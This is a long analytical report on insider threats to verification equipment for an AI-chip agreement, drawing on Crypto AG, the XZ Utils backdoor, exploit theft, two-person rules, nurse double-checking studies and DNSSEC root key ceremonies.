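The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments, and its owners wanted some of the machines to be weak. The National Security Archive (2020) traces the arrangement to a 1951 meeting between the founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. The American and West German intelligence services bought the firm together in 1970. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), the firm exported devices whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries were customers. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

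Most of the staff at Crypto AG didn't know that the company's encryption machines were rigged. The *Washington Post* reported in 2020 that one engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm strong enough to worry the Americans, and that the factory had put it into 50 machines before executives noticed and stopped production. Honest engineers are therefore a limited safeguard if somebody above them decides what the company ships.

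In 1992 Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. Journalists later obtained a leaked 96-page internal CIA history that proved who the owners were, and published their findings in February 2020, half a century after the purchase. The National Security Archive describes both the CIA history and a German oral history.

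Swiss foreign intelligence had known about the weakness in Crypto AG's equipment since 1993. It told no defence minister until 2019, and in the meantime collected technical details so that it could read the messages too. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary, adds that apart from the service's successive heads, at most two of its employees knew. This weakens the case for buying treaty equipment from a neutral country, since its government may prefer to exploit a weakness it finds.

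GPDel believes that the Swiss authorities never received weak machines from Crypto AG, partly because they could inspect the devices and influence the design. It says this was possible only with a manufacturer in Switzerland. This is some evidence that inspection by the customer helps. But a second Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF later named as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the federal government, so buying from a Swiss manufacturer did not guarantee secure equipment.

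### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression program found on most Linux computers that one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful fixes in October 2021. The following spring, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. They kept pressing him after he mentioned long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and The Intercept (2024) notes that, as co-maintainer, Tan no longer needed anyone's approval.

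In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that let its owner run commands on some machines without logging in. Collin confirmed on the project's site that Tan created and signed the release packages (Tukaani, 2024). The code that activated the backdoor was only in those packages, so someone who had read every line of the public source files would have missed it.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because logins on a test system had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8. He traced the delay and some odd errors to XZ Utils and published a warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), less than five weeks after the first bad release. Few systems outside test versions of Linux had installed the compromised software by then.

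Tan had done more than two years of good work, which is better evidence of reliability than many employers require. Nobody had asked Freund to inspect the program. Public software has many users, any of whom might notice a half-second delay, while a network tap that only treaty staff may open has hardly any. A stranger would at least find it harder to join the tap's development as a volunteer. Publishing the tap's software and having outsiders build the release from source would keep some of the benefit of having many users. The same practice would have exposed the difference between Tan's packages and his source files.

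### Peter Williams

An engineer who knows a device's flaws may be able to defeat it without touching it. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* describes Trenchant as dealing in spyware and undisclosed software flaws. Over three years Williams stole eight components of exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into devices. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he sold them to a Russian broker that openly counts the Russian government among its customers. The written contracts also provided for further payments for technical support. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to just over seven years in February 2026.

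The company had learned in October 2024 that an unauthorised broker had one of its products, according to *TechCrunch*'s account of the court papers. It put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. The FBI later built the case against him.

Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, so he had presumably passed strict vetting. The sales were worth up to $4 million to him and cost his later employer $35 million. The people who test treaty equipment will compile lists of its weaknesses, and a state prepared to spend billions on evading an agreement could easily afford $4 million for such a list.

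### How arms control checks equipment from the other side

These three cases came to light through a leaked history, a slow login and stolen goods in the wrong hands. Arms controllers have looked for a more dependable way to detect tampering, because the host fears that an instrument measuring its nuclear warhead will reveal the design, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the instrument. Specialists call the work of satisfying the inspector *authentication* and the work of satisfying the host *certification*. It is hard to do both, because whichever side last had the instrument in private could have altered it.

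One answer is to design the equipment together. In a project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian engineers jointly designed and built a simple radiation detector that shows a red or green light and hides the underlying measurement. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose joint design for devices that govern AI chips, with a detailed justification for every design choice, so that a choice made for a hidden purpose stands out. They also consider having rival blocs supply overlapping parts.

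They mention DES, an American encryption standard of the 1970s, as a design that people suspected the National Security Agency of weakening. The agency did favour a short key, but the unexplained tables that caused much of the suspicion turned out to protect against an attack that was then secret. This history supports their proposal, because explaining each choice would protect honest designers from false accusations, though some governments would have to reveal what they know.

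The factory may not build the equipment to the jointly agreed design, so the supplier delivers more units than the inspectors need, and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart and check. They don't use the dismantled units, because someone could alter them during reassembly.

Random allocation would be especially useful in a data centre. Suppose a Prover needs altered sensors on all ten racks of a secret project. If it can choose which sensors go there, it has to alter only ten out of perhaps ten thousand, and an inspector who dismantles 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. If inspectors allocate the sensors by lot, the Prover has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting altered sensors on all ten racks, even if it alters half of the total. Inspectors who dismantled five would then have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor,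 provided that they could recognise the alteration. Spare parts also have to be allocated by lot, because a repair technician who picks his own replacement could put an altered sensor exactly where the Prover needs it.

Recognising an alteration inside a chip takes an electron microscope. Endres Puschner and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), compared images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all on the most modern chip, whose 28-nanometre technology is far coarser than that of current AI chips. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design among the unsolved research problems. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements* (2019), avoided the problem by building a warhead detector around a 1970s processor, whose makers could hardly have sabotaged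 it for a use that nobody had yet thought of. A simple power logger might be built around such a processor, but a network tap has to handle far too much data for one.

Dismantling the equipment can't reveal a corrupted reference recording either, because the hardware is sound. Kimpson compares the recording to the template in warhead verification, a weapon that inspectors accept as genuine and measure the others against. The difficult part is showing that the template weapon is genuine.

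### Can employers screen out the bad ones?

Careful selection seems a sensible safeguard for any job that will always depend on one person. The US armed forces run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. It begins with background and medical checks, and supervisors then keep watching for signs such as drug use, debt or erratic behaviour. In the late 1970s it removed roughly 4 per cent of its members each year, which is a good reason to keep checking after recruitment. But such a programme mostly finds people whose lives are visibly going wrong, and a calm engineer who has decided to help another state may show none of the signs.

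Lie detectors do not solve this problem. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought polygraph screening was likely to be.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch 80 per cent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
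| Lenient enough to spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. This is because spies are rare, so even a considerably better test would have the same problem. The strict setting would also reject 16% of honest engineers, which would be a serious loss to a treaty if only a few hundred people in the world understand the equipment.

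In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan use cases from nuclear sites and elsewhere to warn organisations not to assume that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will act on warning signs, or that insider threats arise only in other organisations. One case is Bruce Ivins, the US Army biologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins kept his access to the laboratory even after he wrote to a colleague about his paranoid thoughts. The cases are all failures, so they can't show how many traitors screening has deterred. Bunn and Sagan treat screening as one of several protections an organisation needs, because they assume somebody will get past the first.

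Who screens the engineers also matters when the two sides are rivals. Vetting by the Prover selects for loyalty to the Prover, so it screens out likely whistleblowers, and the Verifier can't send its own investigators to interview an engineer's neighbours.

### Orders that an honest engineer has to obey

The law may require even an honest engineer to help a state's intelligence services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The article is broad, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies in practice, but a foreign Verifier could hardly rely on the narrowest reading.

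Democracies have such powers too. An Australian act of 2018 lets agencies require technology companies to help them get at data and punish people who disclose the request, but forbids them to demand a "systemic weakness". In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing software that the phone would accept only with Apple's signature. Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI then found another way in and dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel engineers to write and sign such software.

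Apple could fight its order in public because the order was public. An engineer who receives a secret order can comply, resign or risk prison, and the Verifier will not hear about any of these choices. A treaty could include a promise not to use such powers on verification staff, but outsiders could not check that a government was keeping it. It would be safer to arrange the work so that an order to one person achieves nothing. Adding a second engineer is not enough if both are citizens of the same country, because their government can give them both the same order.

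## Do two-person rules work?

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in any sensitive act. It seems like the natural safeguard when a repair engineer works alone or a custodian has sole access to a safe. The US military has relied on such a rule for decades to protect nuclear weapons, and its version requires much more than a second signature.

### What the military version requires

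The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. Units set up no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed the Personnel Reliability Program, finished safety training and learned the task's safety requirements. The instruction also requires that each can "promptly detect an incorrect act". A US Department of Energy order adds that both must be in a position to do so. A guard who faces the corridor therefore doesn't count as the second person, and neither does a colleague who can't tell a proper repair from sabotage.

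The US Department of Defense also limits what the pair may know. Its two-person teams that can reach a weapon may not include anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways to defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorised use. Team members should know the correct procedure but not how to get round the safeguards. A treaty could likewise keep the people who test network taps for weaknesses off the crews that repair the taps.

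Equipment sometimes enforces the two-person rule. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, the two officers' key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. More often the rule depends on people following an instruction, and the Air Force lets them break it when an emergency immediately threatens staff or a weapon. That exception is reasonable on an American base, but in a data centre the Prover controls the fire alarm and could set it off to get the rule suspended.

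People can also fail to realise that the rule applies. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. They thought the missiles were unarmed, so they didn't use the nuclear safeguards. Several crews should have checked the missiles, and the navigator who inspected the load looked only at the wing whose missiles really were unarmed. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads.

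### The Walker ring

John Walker was a key custodian who could work alone. He joined the US Navy as a radioman in 1955 and, according to USNI News (2014), received a top secret cryptographic clearance and passed the Personnel Reliability Program. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says he sold secrets to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976. He photographed key lists, the printed settings that operators loaded into their cipher machines. With the settings and knowledge of the machine, the Soviets could read messages without breaking the cipher.

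After Walker retired, his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a communications specialist, kept supplying material. Walker also recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested all four in 1985, after Walker's former wife reported him. Wilson and Marcus (1985) reported in *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached* that the ring had let the Soviets read some of the Navy's most secret messages to the fleet. A 1989 US Naval Institute article argues that two decades of military "failures" should have alerted the American services. But a photographed key list stays in the safe, so counting the lists would not have shown one missing.

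The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* describes the Navy's initial plans for general security measures: giving fewer people access to secrets, having commanders evaluate their security officers in person and checking briefcases at random. The change to key handling went further. A Navy veteran, commenting on a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005), recalled that cryptographic material then required two-person control, which he called "a scheduling nightmare". The US government now calls the practice *two-person integrity*. The most sensitive keys sit behind two locks, nobody may know both combinations, and each person present must be able to recognise a breach of procedure. Electronic distribution has since reduced the number of people who handle keys in readable form.

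A second person at the safe would have denied Walker time alone with a camera. It might not have stopped him, since he persuaded another custodian, Whitworth, to join him. But Whitworth took over from Walker rather than working beside him, and under a two-person rule Walker would have needed an accomplice on the right shift at every posting. This argument is strong, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Navy changed several things at once, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate, and the record doesn't include rings that were never caught.

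The lesson also did not spread beyond key custody. The National Security Agency (NSA) announced a two-person rule for system administrators only after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computer systems, copied a large number of secret files in 2013. Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA was still not consistently locking its server racks.

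### How much does a second pair of eyes help with mistakes?

Two people who each make a certain mistake one time in a hundred will both make it one time in ten thousand, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983) describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). This method can be used to calculate how often both people will make the mistake when their mistakes are related.

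Let N be the chance that each person errs when working independently. If the first person errs, the chance that the second does too depends on how closely their work is connected. The table lists five levels of connection and the second person's chance of error at each level when N = 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance the second also errs | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both err | Improvement on one person |
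|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | None |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the same form:

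P(second errs, given that the first has) = a + (1 − a)·N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which can be 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It plays much the same role as β in the beta-factor model. When N is small, the chance that both people err is close to a·N, so a second person can't cut mistakes by a factor of more than 1/a. At high dependence, where a is 1/2, that limit is two. Even if both people became ten times as careful, adding the second person would still only halve the number of mistakes. A treaty body that has already hired careful people will therefore gain more from separating their work than from training them further.

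Swain and Guttmann thought complete independence between a worker and a checker was "most unusual". They expected more dependence when two tasks were close together in time or space, or served the same function. Two technicians who inspect the same rack at the same moment would meet all three conditions.

The numbers are engineering judgements. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they made "no apology" for relying on their own expertise, and they were mainly concerned with successive tasks by one person. Yang and Park find no documented basis for the values of a, which analysts have used unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's first estimates come from students operating a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. These estimates are probably too high, because each rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the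 examples include only pairs with at least one such case. Even so, all are well above the 5 per cent that THERP calls low. In a preliminary analysis, dependence was weaker when the two actions involved different parts of the display.

Swain and Guttmann also mention *negative* dependence, in which one person's failure makes the other's less likely. They give rivalry between workers as a possible cause, then set it aside because power station staff usually cooperate. Inspectors from two hostile states might well be an exception, since each would want to find the other's mistakes. Nobody has measured this, and the formulas don't cover deliberate wrongdoing, where the first person may have chosen the second.

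### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals have tested two-person checks more than anyone else. Many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The check is *independent* if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without learning the first nurse's answer. It is *primed* if the first nurse gives information that may influence the second, for instance by asking, "That's ten milligrams, isn't it?"

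Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously.

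In a much larger observational study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) then showed how rare independent checks can be. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these.

| What the nurses did when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
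|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0 per cent |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5 per cent |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5 per cent |

On paper, the nurses almost always followed the rule. But double-checking made no detectable difference to errors where the rule applied. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

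Where checking was optional, nurses checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses than for unchecked ones. Nurses may have checked more carefully when they had chosen to, or those who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks to study, too few to say much about whether those work.

A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They prepared simulated medicines with errors planted among them, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent check. Single nurses caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and missed about 34 per cent, while pairs caught 77.7 per cent and missed about 22 per cent. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have missed only about 11 per cent. THERP's formula for high dependence gives almost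 exactly the 22 per cent observed, even though these nurses were checking separately. Some planted errors may have been hard for everybody to catch, which would produce the same pattern without either nurse influencing the other.

Experienced nurses caught 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent in pairs, close to what the formula for moderate dependence predicts. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. They caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which suggests that they relied on the second checker.

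Some errors are also much easier for a second person to see. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) put nurses through a simulated emergency. According to a table from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, single nurses noticed a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time and pairs noticed it every time. For a wrong dose, the figures were only 9 and 33 per cent. ECRI also lists a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicine meant for another patient. The nurses caught 15 per cent of these errors with a general checklist and 80 per cent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. A good checklist may therefore help more than a second person.

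Two people can check the step where an error occurred and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice that it was wrong.

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that standard, an inspector who reads a serial number from her colleague's clipboard and agrees with it has not checked anything, and neither have several signers who all trust one display. Independent checks take time and space. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, find that nurses skip or weaken checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also note that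 junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A treaty inspector paired with her own head of mission would face the same difficulty.

### Partners in dishonesty

A nurse's colleague has nothing to gain from a wrong dose, but a key custodian's partner might gain a great deal if whoever bribes the custodian also offers the partner a bribe. Anti-corruption offices often recommend the two-person rule, which they call the *four-eyes principle*, but laboratory experiments have provided little support for it.

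Jan Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) used a standard bribery game in which some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The pairs were more corrupt. Schikora read the pairs' messages and found that talk of profit dominated their decisions and crowded out altruistic arguments.

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found something similar in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015). One player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled privately and reported too. If the numbers matched, each earned that number of euros. Honest pairs would report matching numbers about 17 per cent of the time. The real pairs reported matches about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people who made both rolls themselves. Lying fell when Weisel and Shalvi changed either partner's payment so that the two no longer gained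 equally.

Later work supports the general finding. Wouda and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and again saw far more doubles than chance allows. In *Collaborative dishonesty* (2021), Margarita Leib and colleagues combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Participants lied more when their partners lied, in later rounds, and when more money was at stake. They lied less when somebody outside the group would suffer.

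People can lie more in groups even when they don't share the payment. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig showed people a die roll on a screen and paid them according to the number they reported. About six in ten lied when alone, and nearly nine in ten lied after chatting in a group of three. The increase was similar whether or not one member's lie earned money for the others. The groups gave more arguments for lying than for honesty, and their members afterwards thought honesty was less expected of them.

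These results are a serious warning about pairs who share a bonus and a deadline and can talk privately. They are weaker evidence about pairs who guard a vault, because the players in the dice game could not see each other's rolls and had no duty to report a lie. A custodian's partner watches the act and risks prison by keeping quiet. The sums were also small, and the victims were usually remote.

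People who work under a real two-person rule can still cheat together. In January 2014 the US Air Force suspended about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, roughly half of those stationed there, for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it. The tests affected their careers, and helping a colleague probably seemed harmless. The case shows that a unit can pick its members carefully, train them to watch one another and still develop a shared habit of lying to its superiors, though it doesn't show that the officers would have launched a missile together. Vendor staff who routinely sign for checks they skipped would have a similar habit.

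### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Each new guard is another potential insider. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect others to notice trouble, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may also take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

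The assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is an example of the insider problem. In October 1984 two of her own guards, one of whom she had known for about ten years, shot her. Both were Sikhs angry about the army's attack on the Golden Temple, their religion's holiest site, so the same grievance had turned both of them against her. Inexperienced nurses caught fewer errors when a colleague would check after them, which is good evidence of shirking, although they were not guards. Evidence that managers overcompensate is harder to find, but a Verifier that sends inspectors in pairs might decide that it can halve the number of chips they examine.

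Supporters of two-person rules can reply that Sagan's insider problem concerns people who can do harm alone. If each of ten custodians has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is, but only a 1.6 per cent chance that at least two are, which is how many it would take to open a safe under the rule. The two would also have to find each other and get onto the same shift. The advantage shrinks if one recruit brings in another, as Walker did.

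The reply doesn't cover every kind of harm. One member of a pair can still memorise a secret, attack the other or refuse to take part. Suppose adding a second person halves the rate of serious mistakes, from one task in a hundred to one in two hundred. If she has more than a 1 in 200 chance per task of doing equal harm herself, it would be safer for the first person to work alone. Few employees are that dangerous. But betrayal may do far more damage than an accident, and if it does a thousand times as much, the limit drops to 1 in 200,000. A second technician who only holds the torch while a colleague replaces a sensor easily meets that standard, but one who gains access to the data centre's AI models might not.

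Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses a mathematical model to study how many agencies a government should assign to one task. Duplication can help when the agencies want something different from the government, but it helps less when one of them already shares the government's aims, because each may leave the effort to the others. A Verifier might therefore gain a lot by adding its own observer to a vendor's repair crew, and rather little by adding a second observer whom it trusts as much as the first.

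### Where a second person adds most

The rule suits brief physical acts that a trained person can recognise as wrong. Much of the work in an AI agreement is not like that, so the benefit would vary considerably between jobs. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has tested the rule on these tasks.

| Task | What can the second person see? | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a key card from a safe | The whole act | Large |
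| Replacing a sensor in a rack | Most of it, if she knows the equipment | Large |
| Counting chips | The same chips, which she can recount herself | Large for mistakes, if she doesn't hear the first total |
| Witnessing a calibration recording | The servers, but not what software they run | Small, unless she controls the software |
| Deciding whether a project counts as safety research | A description that the company wrote | Small |
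| Approving firmware from its hash | A string of characters | Very small |

For the tasks near the top of the table, how an employer chooses and treats the pair matters as much as having two people. Partners should learn who they will work with only shortly before a job. Neither should depend on the other for promotion, and they should not share a bonus for finishing on time. Anyone must be able to stop a job without proving that her partner was dishonest, because a junior technician will seldom make that accusation on suspicion alone. If the Verifier plants altered seals to test its inspectors, it should count only what the second person finds before she hears her partner's answer.

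The rule also makes delays more likely. If each of two named custodians is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, nobody can open the safe nearly 10 per cent of the time. With four trained custodians, any two of whom may open it, that falls to about 0.05 per cent, although a recruiter then has six pairs to choose from instead of one.

For tasks near the bottom of the table, the second person needs different work. An engineer could rebuild the file from its source code and compare the result, instead of watching a colleague approve a hash. She wouldn't need to be in the same room, or even the same country.

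## What does a key ceremony prove, and what does it leave to trust?

A *key ceremony* takes the two-person rule much further. A group of people in one room follows a published script to create or use an important key, and outsiders can check the recording afterwards. The best-documented ceremonies are those for the internet's root zone, the top level of its directory of names, because the organisers publish their scripts, logs and video.

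### Who holds the root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers. Each level of the DNS authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root key is at the top of this chain. Someone who misused the root key could make forged answers look genuine and send people's email or web browsers to the wrong computers.

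ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, controls the root key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The American company Verisign has a second key, which signs the root zone's day-to-day contents. About four times a year, ICANN uses the root key to approve the keys Verisign will use in the next quarter. According to the RFC Editor's *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, the reason to trust a key at the top of the chain comes from outside the DNSSEC protocol. The ceremonies are meant to provide that reason.

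IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven *crypto officers* to take part before the HSM that holds the root key will sign. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five of them. All must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

In theory, requiring three of seven officers is a good compromise. If each officer independently has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least three are disloyal is about 1 in 3,800. If each is independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time, about one ceremony in 166,000 would have fewer than three officers available.

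IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the other means of access among several people.

| Role | What the person holds | Outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that fits every officer's deposit box | No |
| Internal witness | No key, but the administrator can't enter the ceremony room without one | No |
| First safe controller | The combination of the safe containing the HSMs | No |
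| Second safe controller | The combination of the safe containing the deposit boxes | No |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | Yes |
| Recovery shareholder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | Yes |

### The ceremony of 12 August 2026

IANA's cryptographic key manager, Foley (2026), announced on 31 March that the 62nd ceremony would take place in El Segundo, California, on 12 August, with the next day in reserve. Verisign's Duane Wessels writes in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* that Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys it wants signed a month or two before each ceremony. The public can watch online, and a few people can attend. IANA advises them in *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) to read the draft script first.

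On the day, staff escort the crypto officers into the ceremony room. The two safe controllers open their safes, and each officer's box opens only with both the officer's own key and the administrator's guard key. Staff also take a laptop from the safe and start it from a read-only disc. A witness can compare the disc's hash with the published one. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), written for another operator's ceremony, has the administrator read all 64 digits of the hash aloud while an outside witness writes them down.

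Three officers' cards then unlock the HSM, and the laptop displays the hash of Verisign's file as 32 ordinary words. In a 2022 ceremony the first two were "ringbolt" and "sardonic". A Verisign representative, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words for the file Verisign sent. If everyone agrees that these words match those on the screen, the administrator tells the program to sign.

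IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four signing logs. ICANN was due to change the root key in October, so the group signed four alternative sets: one for going ahead, one for waiting and two for backing out. This let ICANN and Verisign postpone or undo the change without calling everyone together again, but it also meant that the witnesses approved all four sets and other people chose between them later.

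The published record includes video from three cameras, logs from the laptop and an HSM, an annotated copy of the script, and a certificate for the destruction of two old HSMs. Departures from the script, called *exceptions*, are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the Latin American internet address registry, said the April 2025 ceremony was the first without exceptions in the officer's two years in the role. A treaty body should probably worry more about records that never contain exceptions, because staff may be signing for steps they skipped.

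### Who could sign without whom?

A crypto officer can't sign alone. She can't enter the building's secure rooms without an escort or open her own box without the administrator, and her card is useless without two other cards and the HSM. The recovery shareholders can't sign either, even if all seven conspire, because the encrypted backups are in the operator's safes.

The officers' power to stop the staff is weaker. Under the 2022 procedure, an administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers could reach everything except the cards, and could get the cards by forcing open three deposit boxes. The PIN would not delay them, because IANA's policy sets it to "11223344" for every card. The cameras and alarms might expose the group, although a system administrator on the staff holds the alarm codes. The officers would also find their boxes broken into at the next ceremony, so their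 keys make misuse detectable but not impossible. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

Staff also control the rooms, the script and the list of officers. The operator also maintains the signing program and its settings, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) covers. A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives approves all critical decisions, including changes to the policy that sets the quorum.

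### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, during maintenance shortly before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm because IANA's procedure requires each ceremony to be held at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes a separately scripted and filmed session for maintaining one of the safes, held the day before the main ceremony.

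The estimate of one failed ceremony in 166,000 assumes that officers are absent for unrelated reasons, but in spring 2020 the pandemic kept almost all of them from travelling, a common-cause failure. Some posted their box keys to ICANN's staff, who used the cards while the officers watched by video. The group produced signatures for nine months instead of three, under a policy IANA had revised about two weeks earlier to allow signing further in advance. Normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

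These measures kept the internet's directory working, and ICANN had no obvious alternative. But for a time the staff had both the officers' keys and signatures covering the months ahead, which the quorum normally keeps from them. Two rival states would need to agree on such an exception before an emergency, since neither would want to send its keys to the other during one.

The rules for a lost or stolen root key relax the quorum further. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) requires the operator to create an interim key within 48 hours, using "the best available means", if there is no time for a ceremony. A proper ceremony must follow within 90 days.

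### Did the 2026 key change work?

ICANN had changed the root key only once before, in October 2018. Wessels and Arends explain that the change came a year late because signals from some resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, had suggested that those resolvers were not ready. ICANN created another key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer of its HSMs was about to stop supporting them. It moved to a different maker's HSMs and created the present key in April 2024.

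The new key took over on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, only isolated reports of problems such as undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu and an ASUS router that recognised only the old key.

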